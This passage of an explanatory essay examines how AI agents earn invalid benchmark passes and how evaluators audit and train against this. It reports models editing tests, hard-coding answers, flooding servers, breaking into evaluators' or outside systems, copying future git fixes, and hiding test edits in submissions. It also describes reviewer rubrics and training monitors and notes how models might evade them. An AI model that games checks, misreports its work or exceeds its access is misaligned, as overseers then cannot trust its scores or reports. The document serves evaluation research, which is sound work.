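Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any version that the original human fix or an empty change could still pass. They couldn't run this check on tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short competition-style problems, because it has no standard solutions.

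GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some wrote code that detected the test and returned the value needed to pass, or an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Others counted how often the tests had called a function, so that the function could give one answer on the first call and a different answer on the second.

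An agent could do all of this on a programmer's own machine, and real projects also contain wrong tests, so the availability test accepts all these passes. A user who relied on that test would conclude that GPT-5 had solved three quarters of a set of impossible tasks.

The instructions may be partly to blame. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% under a strict prompt with instructions to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape its code around the tests. An agent told only to "implement the function" might reasonably assume that the tests show what the user really wants. This explanation is weaker for larger projects, since the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

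Giving agents a way to stop helped more there. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit a phrase that asked for human help and ended the attempt. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. However, agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work.

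These models are now old. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested newer ones on nine hard programming problems whose checkers are faulty by accident. Most of the checkers accept only one answer where the problem allows several, so an agent's correct program can still fail.

Across eight models, agents hard-coded answers or edited the test files in 23.6% of runs. The rate was 55.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.1% for Claude Fable 5. The average overstates the rate for current models as a whole, because Gomez left out six others that had done this in less than 8% of their trial runs, including two that never did it. The figures also aren't comparable with GPT-5's 76%, since each of Gomez's problems had an honest solution. Still, the behaviour appears to have persisted into 2026 in some models and nearly disappeared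 in others.

### Flooding the server

CVE-Bench, the benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, had the highest rate of successful cheating in CAISI's logs. On one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a vulnerability by sending the target server a specially formatted request that would put it into an endless loop. The scoring system checked only whether the server had stopped responding. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data.

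CAISI found that several models, including Opus 4, o3 and o4-mini, caused the required effect on some of the 15 tasks without using the intended vulnerability. Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in 4.8% of the logs for this benchmark, compared with 0.3% for Cybench and 0.1% for code lookups on SWE-bench Verified.

Flooding a server is a real method of attack, and it needs nothing that exists only on a test machine. Whether the pass is valid depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The pass shows that GPT-4o can take a badly protected website offline, but it is no evidence that the agent can turn a published vulnerability into a working attack, because flooding a server requires no understanding of the vulnerability.

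A government office that used the score to judge how dangerous a model is would probably care whether the model can exploit the vulnerability, since people have been able to flood servers for decades without AI. One way to tell an exploit from a flood is to repeat the attack on a copy of the server with the vulnerability repaired. The exploit will fail there, but a flood will still succeed.

Even for the first question, an evaluator should compare the test server with real ones, many of which limit the size of a request or cut off a client that sends too much data. If the test server had no such limits, the agent relied on a weakness that its real targets might not share, and the pass would fail the availability test. When naming the resource in step 1, the evaluator therefore has to include missing defences as well as files.

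### Systems outside the task

An agent may also get what it needs by entering a system that nobody asked it to touch. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, which they could reach but had no permission to enter.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a smaller case, in which staff had accidentally made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

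The availability test would reject a pass that a model got by taking the answer from the evaluator's systems, since no evaluator holds the answer to a real user's problem. The test gives the wrong result when the agent takes something that is also available in deployment. Suppose a manager asks an agent to finish a sales report, and the figures for one region are in a folder that the manager isn't allowed to open. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old script, logs in and copies the figures. The password works in deployment, so the agent would produce a complete report next month too.

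The obvious repair is to judge availability by the access rights in the reference deployment. The manager has no right to open the folder, so an agent working for the manager has none either, and the figures count as unavailable. This verdict is correct, but the evaluator reaches it by testing what the manager is permitted to do, regardless of whether the folder exists or the password works.

### The reply that the test concerns information

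A defender of the availability test can answer that it was never meant for most of these cases. CAISI refers to realistic availability only when it defines solution contamination, and treats grader gaming as a separate class. On this view, it is unfair to fault the test for accepting a disabled assertion, which it was not designed to detect.

The reply succeeds for the disabled assertion and the flooded server. Neither agent learned anything it shouldn't have known. An evaluator can classify both cases as grader gaming and judge them by whether the agent did the intended task.

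The reply is weaker for code written to fit visible tests. In the most common form of hard-coding in Gomez's experiment, an agent opened the file of test cases, read the expected outputs, and wrote a program that returned them. The shortcut required information from that file, but the availability test is correct that a programmer could have read it too. The fault is in how the agent used the contents, which a test about access can't detect.

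Sometimes an agent games the grader to get information. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits that revealed a task's hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. The availability test catches this kind of grader gaming, because users' problems don't come with hidden tests.

The break-in for the sales figures is the hardest case for a defender of the test. The agent took information, which is what the test covers, and on a literal reading the break-in passes. Moving the case to another class doesn't help, so the defender can exclude it only by counting permission as part of availability.

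The reply also has a practical drawback. An evaluator who applied only the availability test to CAISI's logs would have missed the largest group of invalid passes, those on CVE-Bench. The test needs to be combined with another criterion, and evaluators have proposed several that could supplement or replace it.

### Rules, acts and intended abilities

Under AISI's definition, a model cheats if it takes an action outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden by the rules in order to reach its goal by a route the task was not meant to permit or should not permit. This definition suits AISI's cybersecurity tests, where an agent has to hack its way to a hidden string of characters and only the stated limits distinguish the intended hacking from cheating.

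Gomez instead lists forbidden acts. A run counts as reward hacking if the agent hard-codes an answer or changes a test file, even if its solution is correct. The agent may read the test files.

The third criterion is whether the agent passed by using the ability that the task was supposed to measure. Hamin and Edelman use this criterion in their general definition of cheating, and Shao and colleagues apply a similar one.

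The table applies each criterion to the shortcuts above. Its column on acts uses the longer written policy that Gomez gave some of the agents, which forbids more than the two acts she counted.

| Shortcut | Availability | Scope and rules | Listed acts | Intended ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the assertion | Accepts | Accepts, unless a rule forbids it | Rejects | Rejects |
| Hard-coding answers from a visible test | Accepts | Accepts, unless a rule forbids it | Rejects | Rejects |
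| Flooding the server | Accepts, if real servers are as weak | Depends on whether the rules require the vulnerability | Not listed | Rejects, if the aim is to test exploitation |
| Taking the sales figures with a found password | Accepts, unless access rights count | Rejects | Not listed | Unclear |

The criterion of scope and rules handles the break-in best, but it depends on someone having written the rules down. Instructions for coding tasks rarely forbid disabling an assertion, and the file containing it is within the task's scope. An evaluator could treat everything the user would object to as out of scope, but would then be guessing at intentions again. Badly written rules also produce false fails. For example, CAISI's former ban on downloading the target's source code in CVE-Bench made a reasonable step count as cheating.

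METR partly fills this gap with a slightly broader definition of cheating, which also includes exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment. An agent that exploited a bug in a grader would therefore be cheating even if no rule mentioned the grader.

A list of acts is easier to apply. Gomez could detect changes to the test files by comparing a digital fingerprint of each file before and after the run, without judging what the agent was thinking. But a list covers only what its author thought of. Gomez's list was written for programming problems and doesn't mention flooding servers or using other people's passwords. The policy's general definition is broader and covers anything that earns a passing score without a correct, general solution to the stated problem. It would cover the flood if the stated problem was to exploit the vulnerability, but the evaluator would then be judging by the purpose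 of the task instead of a list of acts.

The list can also be too strict. It forbids using git history to copy a solution, so the agent that applied the published leap-day fix for the insurance company would break the policy while doing what the company wanted. Even a list of forbidden acts sometimes depends on the agent's purpose. Gomez doesn't count reading the test files as hacking, but the policy forbids reading "evaluation or checker scripts to reverse-engineer the minimum passing intervention". An agent could open such a script to find the least work that will pass or to understand the required output format, and the act would be the same.

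The largest error of the act-based count is that it includes runs with correct solutions. Agents edited a test file in 95 runs across the four main conditions. Gomez tested their programs with separately written checkers and found that the programs were correct in 70 of those runs. The agent had typically solved the problem, seen the faulty checker reject its answer, and changed the checker or its data. Without the policy or a channel for reporting faults, 30 of the 85 runs counted as hacking were of this kind. Excluding them would lower the rate from 23.6% to about 15%.

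The intended-ability criterion classifies these 70 runs correctly, because the agents did solve the problems. It also rules out the disabled assertion without a specific rule against it. However, the designer may never have decided which ability the task measures, as with the blog post in the leap-day example. The criterion can also allow a break-in. If a test is meant to measure hacking, an agent that breaks into the evaluator's own servers has demonstrated that ability, perhaps to a greater degree than the task required. This is why AISI needs its rules about scope.

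The best test to use alongside the availability test therefore depends on the kind of task. In software repair, the user's aim is usually clear and there are too many possible tricks to list, so it works better to check whether the agent used the intended ability. Evaluators need to set explicit limits for hacking tests, because these measure the same skill that makes a break-in possible.

### Valid scores and bad behaviour

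These criteria often lead to different judgments of the same run, partly because they are used to assess different things. Availability and intended ability mainly concern whether a score is good evidence, while rules and forbidden acts mainly concern whether the agent behaved acceptably. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions as an issue that matters for real-world use but is separate from whether a score is good evidence.

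In the 70 runs where the agent edited test files, its solution was sound but its conduct was doubtful. Correcting a wrong test is normal maintenance, but a programmer who did it would tell colleagues. In 68 of these runs, the agent's submitted answer didn't mention the edit. A user would have received a working program and an altered test suite, with no warning that the tests had changed. The score fairly measures the agent's programming ability, though the user would still have good reason to be annoyed.

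Failed attempts at shortcuts don't affect the score. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes on most of its benchmarks. For example, every model it tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string from the wording of the puzzle, and none guessed correctly. Guessing is fairly harmless, but the failed attack on AISI's systems was more worrying than most successful shortcuts.

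In the BrowseComp case the score was slightly inflated, and people can reasonably disagree about the conduct. Anthropic remarked that nobody had told Claude Opus 4.6 to restrict its searches, and The Decoder's heading for the episode begins "Not an alignment failure". The remark partly defends the conduct, because the model's job was to find answers on the web. It is less convincing for the decryption, since people normally encrypt a file to stop others from reading it. The remark doesn't defend the score, and Anthropic didn't use it that way; it reran the affected questions with the leaks removed.

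Asking a model about its conduct may not reveal whether that conduct was legitimate. AISI used another language model to find attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests. Every model it analysed had attempted to cheat some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions, attacking a machine that wasn't the target, or probing the evaluation software for the answer. When asked about these actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Even a model that admitted the action often said it was allowed.

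AISI accepts that some of these answers may come from misunderstanding. A model that misread the rules has behaved less badly than one that understood and ignored them, although both produce the same invalid pass. The models' written reasoning doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases, because the models often wrote nothing about the action when they took it. In some runs, however, a model considered whether the action would be cheating and then went ahead, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

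How often models say cheating is wrong is therefore weak evidence about their motives and no evidence about whether their scores are valid. But it is a reason not to use a model's own account to decide which passing results to keep.

An agent's beliefs about its surroundings also matter for conduct. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* discusses incidents in which Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during cybersecurity tests, sometimes apparently believing the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic called the incidents it had reported "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The essay argues that they could be serious alignment failures, depending on the details.

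It matters how good the agents' reasons were for believing their targets were simulated. If an evaluator tells an agent that everything it can reach is simulated, and the agent then attacks a real company, the evaluator is mostly to blame. Gomez cites a review by Anthropic in which Claude models had explained away signs that their targets were real. An agent that does this whenever such signs get in the way of its goal would be dangerous in real use, even if it sincerely believed the targets were simulated.

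Evaluators who don't keep the two verdicts apart can end up with a score that is hard to interpret. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

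| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

METR's standard method counts attempts that involved cheating as failures. This sensibly denies credit for cheating, but it treats bad conduct as inability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

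A rerun with the loopholes closed would be better evidence than any of these treatments, as it was for the 11 BrowseComp questions. But it would replace only the score, and the record of what the model did when the loopholes were open would still matter to anyone deciding whether to give it access to a company's systems.

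## Applying the test in audits and in training

A person can apply the availability test to a few dozen trajectories by reading them. CAISI had far too many transcripts for that, and a developer training a model needs a judgment on every attempt, so both have to use software, usually another language model. This is somewhat less accurate, because model reviewers make mistakes and because someone has to specify in advance which resources count as available.

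### CAISI's rubric

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three different models review each transcript. Each reviewer receives the transcript, some facts about the task, and a rubric written for that benchmark. The rubric lists the known kinds of cheating, plus an "other" category, and gives examples of what to include and exclude for each. Reviewers return the categories that apply, a justification, the numbers of the relevant messages, and a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI reported a case if the average confidence was at least 5.

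An evaluator can write the availability test into a rubric's include and exclude examples. For a SWE-bench task, the include list would have reading a later commit, and the exclude list would have reading an earlier one. Reviewers can then compare the agent's actions with the examples instead of imagining what a contributor had access to in 2019. But a resource that the rubric's writers didn't think of falls under "other", and the reviewer has to work out its availability without an example.

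CAISI's reviewers can also add an "unintended solution" flag when the cheating led directly to a successful result. This flag serves the same purpose as the contribution step in the availability test. It applies to an agent that copied a secret string from a walkthrough, but not to one that searched for a walkthrough, found nothing useful and solved the puzzle itself.

According to NIST, CAISI began with deliberately overzealous reviewers. They might flag every internet search, for example, and staff removed the false alarms by hand. Cases where the reviewers disagreed helped staff find unclear rules. The reviewers also made many false accusations on hacking puzzles, where designers hide the secret string in many different ways, until CAISI gave the reviewers the intended solutions. CAISI also had to tell them whether each attempt had passed, because they struggled to infer this from the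 transcript. Cursor withheld the result from its auditing agent, which avoids making the agent more suspicious of passes but gives it less information.

### A broad filter before the verdict

Contact with a code-hosting site is a good reason to review a run, but it isn't enough to fail one. For instance, a bug report may link to a small repository that reproduces the bug, and an agent can legitimately download it. A simple filter can therefore select every run that contacted such a site, and a more careful judge can then check whether the agent fetched the fix for its own task. The judges in *Shortcutting the Fix* were told to make a similar distinction within the git history, allowing past commits but counting any attempt to reach future ones as cheating.

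Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, use a filter only as a guide in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. The filter scans each passing trajectory for use of the git history, contact with outside sites and access to files that affect grading. If the agent used the git history, the filter also compares the command's output with the agent's submission. A language model then judges every pass, including those with no warning signs.

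A second model then challenges that verdict. If the first judge accepted the pass, the challenger looks for a violation. If the first judge rejected it, the challenger tests the evidence. When the two disagree, a third model decides. These disagreements changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases.

Shao and colleagues give their judge one suspicious event at a time, along with the task's rules and pointers to the original records. The judge must show that the agent used something the task exposed and that the grader gave credit for the result. Software then checks that the cited files and events exist. The judge correctly cleared every agent in a small set of control cases where the agent had opened a hidden file but not used it in its submission.

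### What the audits counted

Shao and colleagues applied this procedure to 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. The share with a supported finding was 67.0% on Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific problems, 66.7% on AutoLab, and 21.7% or less on every other benchmark. Several benchmarks had no findings. Five of the sets, including those from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, contained only trajectories that already looked suspicious, so their figures don't measure how common shortcuts are.

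The count also includes answers that can pass the availability test. On Frontier Science, most of the agents in question had found the paper that a problem came from and copied its solution. A scientist with the same question could read the same paper, so these answers pass the test if the score represents questions that the literature already covers, but fail if it represents new research. Answers that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average and the rest scored 0.403, so an evaluator interested in new research should discount the reported scores heavily.

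Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing trajectories from five groups of tasks. They call a pass unearned if the agent didn't show the ability that the task was meant to measure. An unearned pass is also a violation if the record shows a specific trick, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a connection between the trick and the grade. The remaining unearned passes mostly reveal weak graders. In one, an agent received full credit for writing all seven tests that the user had requested, even though it put them in a new file and the grading criteria required an existing one.

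The table gives their results for SWE-Bench Pro. The percentages are shares of the passed tasks that they compared.

| Model | Tasks compared | Violations (%) | Other unearned passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 1.9 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4.2 |

An auditor looking only for violations would have found almost nothing wrong with GPT-5.1 Codex, although nearly 30% of its passes were unearned. Repairing the graders would remove most of the inflation in its score, while GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended mainly on access to the answers.

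The large drop in the violation rate among the newest models is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the git history or the network, so the newest models may have had fewer chances to copy. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed a violation on 12 of those. On the 36 tasks that both passed, the violation rate still fell from 66.7% to 11.1%, so the difference in which tasks they passed explains little of the drop.

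Because the availability test doesn't depend on intent, it would also reject some passes that Luo and colleagues might not count as violations, such as one that relied on a fix that appeared in a routine listing of commits.

### How often judges are right

For *Shortcutting the Fix*, two of the researchers checked their model judges against 400 of Qwen's trajectories from 100 tasks under four conditions. They agreed with the judges in 87.8% of cases on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut and in 82.3% on whether a shortcut had succeeded. The judges caught about 71% of the successful shortcuts that the researchers found, and about 81% of the successes they reported were confirmed by the researchers. The researchers and judges agreed on success much less often when the agents worked offline and relied on memory.

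Each of those trajectories had only one human label, so the comparison doesn't show how often two people would agree. Luo and colleagues measured this on a small scale. Two of them labelled the same 39 trajectories and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 (87%). Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 83%, because each of them used the same label for most trajectories. One of the two was consistently harsher. With the three labels of legitimate, unearned and violation, they agreed on 31 trajectories. The model judges matched them on all 31, which is encouraging but leaves out the eight difficult cases where the two people disagreed.

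The share of a judge's flags that are correct also depends on how common cheating is. Shao and colleagues tested their judge on 53 Frontier Science trajectories, 38 of which contained copying. It flagged 29 of those 38 and wrongly flagged two of the 12 in which the agent had derived its answer, so 94% of its flags were correct. If an auditor used the same judge on 1,000 trajectories and only 100 contained copying, those error rates would produce about 76 correct flags and 150 false ones, so only about a third of the flags would be correct. Twelve trajectories are too few to establish the false-alarm rate, but people should check the flagged trajectories by hand when cheating is rare.

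Close agreement between a person and a model doesn't show that the rubric is right. Both can apply it perfectly and still reject the use of an old upstream discussion that any contributor could have read.

### Searches that find nothing

The agents in the NVIDIA study often searched for future commits that the researchers had removed. The highest rate was 60.9%, for DeepSeek on DeepSWE without a network connection.

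Like other failed attempts, such a search shouldn't void the agent's pass. Whether it should count against the agent's conduct depends on what the agent was looking for. NVIDIA's judges treated listing every commit as an attempt to cheat, but they allowed listing branches or tags unless the agent's reasoning showed that it was looking for the answer. A programmer may run any of these commands to check whether a colleague has already started on the bug, so the 60.9% probably includes some ordinary checks as well as attempts to find the finished fix.

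Adams and colleagues had not decided whether their judges at Poolside should flag every attempted shortcut or only the successful ones. An evaluator can report separate figures for passes that depended on material that would be unavailable in real deployment and for attempts to find such material. The second figure is useful to a company that wants to know how the agent will behave on a machine where such material has not been removed.

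### Removing the answer or removing access

An evaluator can prevent a shortcut by keeping the answer out of the places an agent can search, or by blocking access to those places. The first approach usually keeps the benchmark closer to real use. An agent working on a newly written task can use the web but won't find a published fix, like a person working on an open bug. Disconnecting the network also takes away the manuals.

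| Measure | Legitimate help lost | Routes still open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete later commits and other branches | Colleagues' unfinished work | Web, newer packages, memory |
| Delete the whole git history | Past commits as well | Web, newer packages, memory |
| Use private code or newly written tasks | None | Leaks of the code or answers |
| Keep the answers unpublished | None | Leaks, guessing |
| Allow only approved websites | Everything on other sites | Newer packages, memory |
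| Disconnect the network | All online material | Files on the machine, memory |

*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) shows how an evaluator can leave web search on. Its agents receive a complete software project and the identifier of a known vulnerability in one of the libraries it uses, and must decide whether the project is actually at risk and, if not, why. Security analysts routinely do this work and look up the vulnerability online, but they won't find out there whether their own company's program is affected.

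The benchmark has 75 cases, and each took an expert about 30 minutes to label. Shi and colleagues say these labels are not public, so an agent can read about the vulnerability without finding the answer. This protection will last only as long as the labels stay out of the benchmark's public code and data. Shi and colleagues also deleted the git history, which an analyst would normally have.

Keeping the answers unpublished doesn't prevent guessing. An agent that always answered "not affected" would be right about 71% of the time, because that share of the projects is not at risk. The availability test doesn't rule out this strategy, since a user's agent could guess in the same way. Shi and colleagues make it less rewarding by also scoring the agent's reason and using a measure that gives no credit to an agent that never identifies an affected project.

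New tasks are also useful for training. *FrogNano* describes a model trained on about 1,500 environments with synthetic tasks. Another model wrote a problem, a repair and hidden tests for a snapshot of a real project, and the agent never saw the repair or the tests. No maintainer had published a fix for that exact problem, although the project's later releases might have contained related code.

CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. NIST reports that agents in these evaluations had mostly used the internet to install packages, which an evaluator can install beforehand. For cybersecurity tasks, CAISI allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents had good reasons to consult documentation and a public database of factored numbers. Restricting internet access in these ways is easier than setting up a new benchmark, and is probably accurate enough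 for coding tasks that need little outside information.

### When another copy remains

Removing an answer takes more than deleting the copy that one agent found. Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-Bench Pro task by blocking the git command that had revealed a protected commit. The command failed when they repeated it, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and one of seven new attempts read it. After they deleted that copy and ran the task again, no attempt reached the protected material, and one passed legitimately.

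Another of their repairs blocked network access on a task that asked agents to reconstruct a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had each downloaded an existing description from a different repository, so blocking a single address would not have stopped them all. After the repair, each model tried three times. Fable 5 passed once and the others never did. This shows that an honest solution is possible. But an engineer who needed the description would probably want the agent to download it, so whether the repair makes the benchmark more realistic depends on the reference deployment.

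An evaluator should run new attempts after each repair and audit them by the same standard. This tests for other copies of the answer and shows whether an agent can still solve the task. The evidence from Luo and colleagues covers only three tasks, and a few clean attempts can't prove that no other copy exists.

### Turning availability into a rule

The evaluator can also leave a resource accessible and tell the agent not to use it. *Shortcutting the Fix* tests an instruction to write an original solution based only on the current state of the repository, without using the upstream project, commits outside the current branch, copies of the code in installed packages, or recalled code. Every model tried a shortcut in more than half of its attempts before this instruction was added. Adding it reduced the rate to between 9.4% and 14.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual and between 0.9% and 10.3% on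 DeepSWE.

The human check suggests that the judges overstated the improvement. On the 100 sampled tasks with the network on and the instruction in place, the judges found 10 successful shortcuts, while the humans found 33, down from 88 before the instruction was added. The fall is still large, but the sample favoured tasks whose results changed between conditions, so these counts don't apply to the whole benchmark.

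Pass rates are better evidence that the agents stopped downloading fixes. With the instruction and a working network connection, the three models passed 73.4%, 75.3% and 76.9% of their attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual. These rates are within about two points of their pass rates with no network and no instruction, so asking the agents not to look for fixes had almost the same effect on their scores as disconnecting them.

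The availability test requires an auditor to judge whether a contributor would have had the resource. With the instruction, the auditor checks whether the agent broke a rule, which is easier and leaves the agent less excuse. But the rule also bans things that a contributor could have used, such as an old upstream discussion, a colleague's branch or an earlier release. It tells the agent to seek no outside "hints or information in any way", which a cautious model could take to include the manual.

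This problem may have affected GLM on DeepSWE with the network on. Its pass rate fell from 65.5% to 59.9% under the instruction, although the judges had found that shortcuts helped in only 3.2% of its attempts. GLM may have stopped looking up things it was allowed to read, but the difference may also be chance.

A narrower rule would follow the availability test more closely. Poolside's version forbids online solutions or hints "specific to this task" and solutions copied from other branches, tags or logs. It allows documentation but still forbids copying a solution from a colleague's branch. In early tests, it reduced but did not eliminate cheating by a model particularly prone to it. Adams and colleagues see another benefit in stating the rule in the prompt, because a developer can then fairly penalise a model for breaking it.

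### Poolside's weekend jump

Penalties matter because training can turn an occasional shortcut into a habit. One Monday in 2026, Poolside's staff found that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model in training, Laguna M.1, had risen by "20%" over the weekend to about 64%. Adams and colleagues don't specify whether they mean percentage points, so the score started at either about 44% or about 53%. The new score would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

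The staff were suspicious because the model had not improved similarly on other benchmarks. They read its trajectories and found that it was searching the git history for future fixes. In one run, the agent searched all branches for the name of a function, found a recent commit that dealt with the problem and displayed the full change. Poolside removed the extra history, but agents could still search the web for solutions.

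The post doesn't describe the training tasks, so it can't show exactly how the model learned the habit. Reinforcement learning on tasks with the same leak would be enough to explain it, since an attempt that copies the fix earns full reward. Comparing scores across benchmarks is a useful check for any developer, because real progress in programming should usually raise more than one score.

### A monitor with penalties

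*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from the Qwen team, describes an attempt to stop such habits during training. The team had already removed future commits from the training tasks and disconnected the network where a task didn't need it. Agents still searched the repository's history in 21.1% of attempts, and these attempts passed slightly less often than average. Agents retrieved a solution file or something similar in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0% overall. The difference may partly reflect which tasks had retrievable solutions, but a reward that depends only on passing would encourage agents to retrieve them.

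The team therefore added a monitor that records each attempt's commands, network connections, Git operations, opened and edited files, and final code. It compares the record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged fix. Each entry gives the evidence to look for, the risk and the response. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews a sample of attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the list.

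When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the training procedure applies a penalty to individual tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Training makes each token the model wrote more or less likely in future. *FrogNano*'s procedure applies one overall judgement of the attempt to all of the model's tokens, so it reinforces a download command as much as the careful work around it. A token-level penalty can in principle discourage the download without discouraging the rest.

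The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three SWE-bench benchmarks. On average, training with the monitor reduced passes that triggered it from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, and raised passes that didn't trigger it from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at total passes would have chosen the model that copied more.

The same monitor supplied both the penalties and these counts, so the model might have learned to avoid the listed patterns while cheating in other ways. The lower total pass rate is some evidence against this, because a model that had found other cheats that worked equally well would not have lost those passes. An audit by a separate judge would be more convincing.

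### What a wrong verdict would teach

*The Verification Horizon* points out that a faulty test can reward bad code or penalise good code in training. It also reports that removing tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests improved results on two of three benchmarks. That experiment did not cover faulty verdicts from a monitor, so the claims about them below are inferred from how the training works.

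*FrogNano*'s developers run eight attempts at each task and compare their rewards. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is:

A = (R − m) / s

R is the reward for one attempt, m is the average reward of the eight, and s is their standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that two attempts copy the upstream fix and pass, one passes by working from the code alone, one passes after reading an old commit, and four fail. A pass earns 1, and a failure or a rejected pass earns 0. The values of A are then:

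| Attempt | All passes accepted | Only copying rejected | Old commit rejected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the fix | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| Read an old commit | +1.00 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Worked from the code alone | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Failed | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

A false pass rewards copying as much as honest work, and it does more harm on a task that is too hard for the model. If the two copied attempts are the only ones that pass, their value rises to +1.73. Training then encourages copying most strongly on the tasks where the model most needs to learn another approach.

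A false fail penalizes a model for reading an old commit as if it had copied the fix. If this happens often enough in training, the model may stop reading the project's history, even though reading it helps programmers avoid breaking things. The benchmark might not reveal the damage if its tasks can be solved without that history.

When the evidence is unclear, a developer could leave the attempt out of the comparison, so that it gets neither a reward nor a penalty. This discards some training data, and if the monitor gives unclear results for most lookups, the model will learn little about which ones are acceptable.

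Training on correct verdicts can still give a model the wrong habit for some users. A penalty for opening a merged pull request suits a model that will work on new bugs, but the same model may later work for the insurance company with the outdated date library, which wants it to find the published fix. The developer could penalise a lookup only when the task's instructions forbid it, which would teach a narrower habit, and could include other tasks that reward finding a published fix. The model might then learn to look for fixes whenever nobody has forbidden it. The insurance company wants this behaviour, but it would still inflate scores on a benchmark that has no instructions about lookups.
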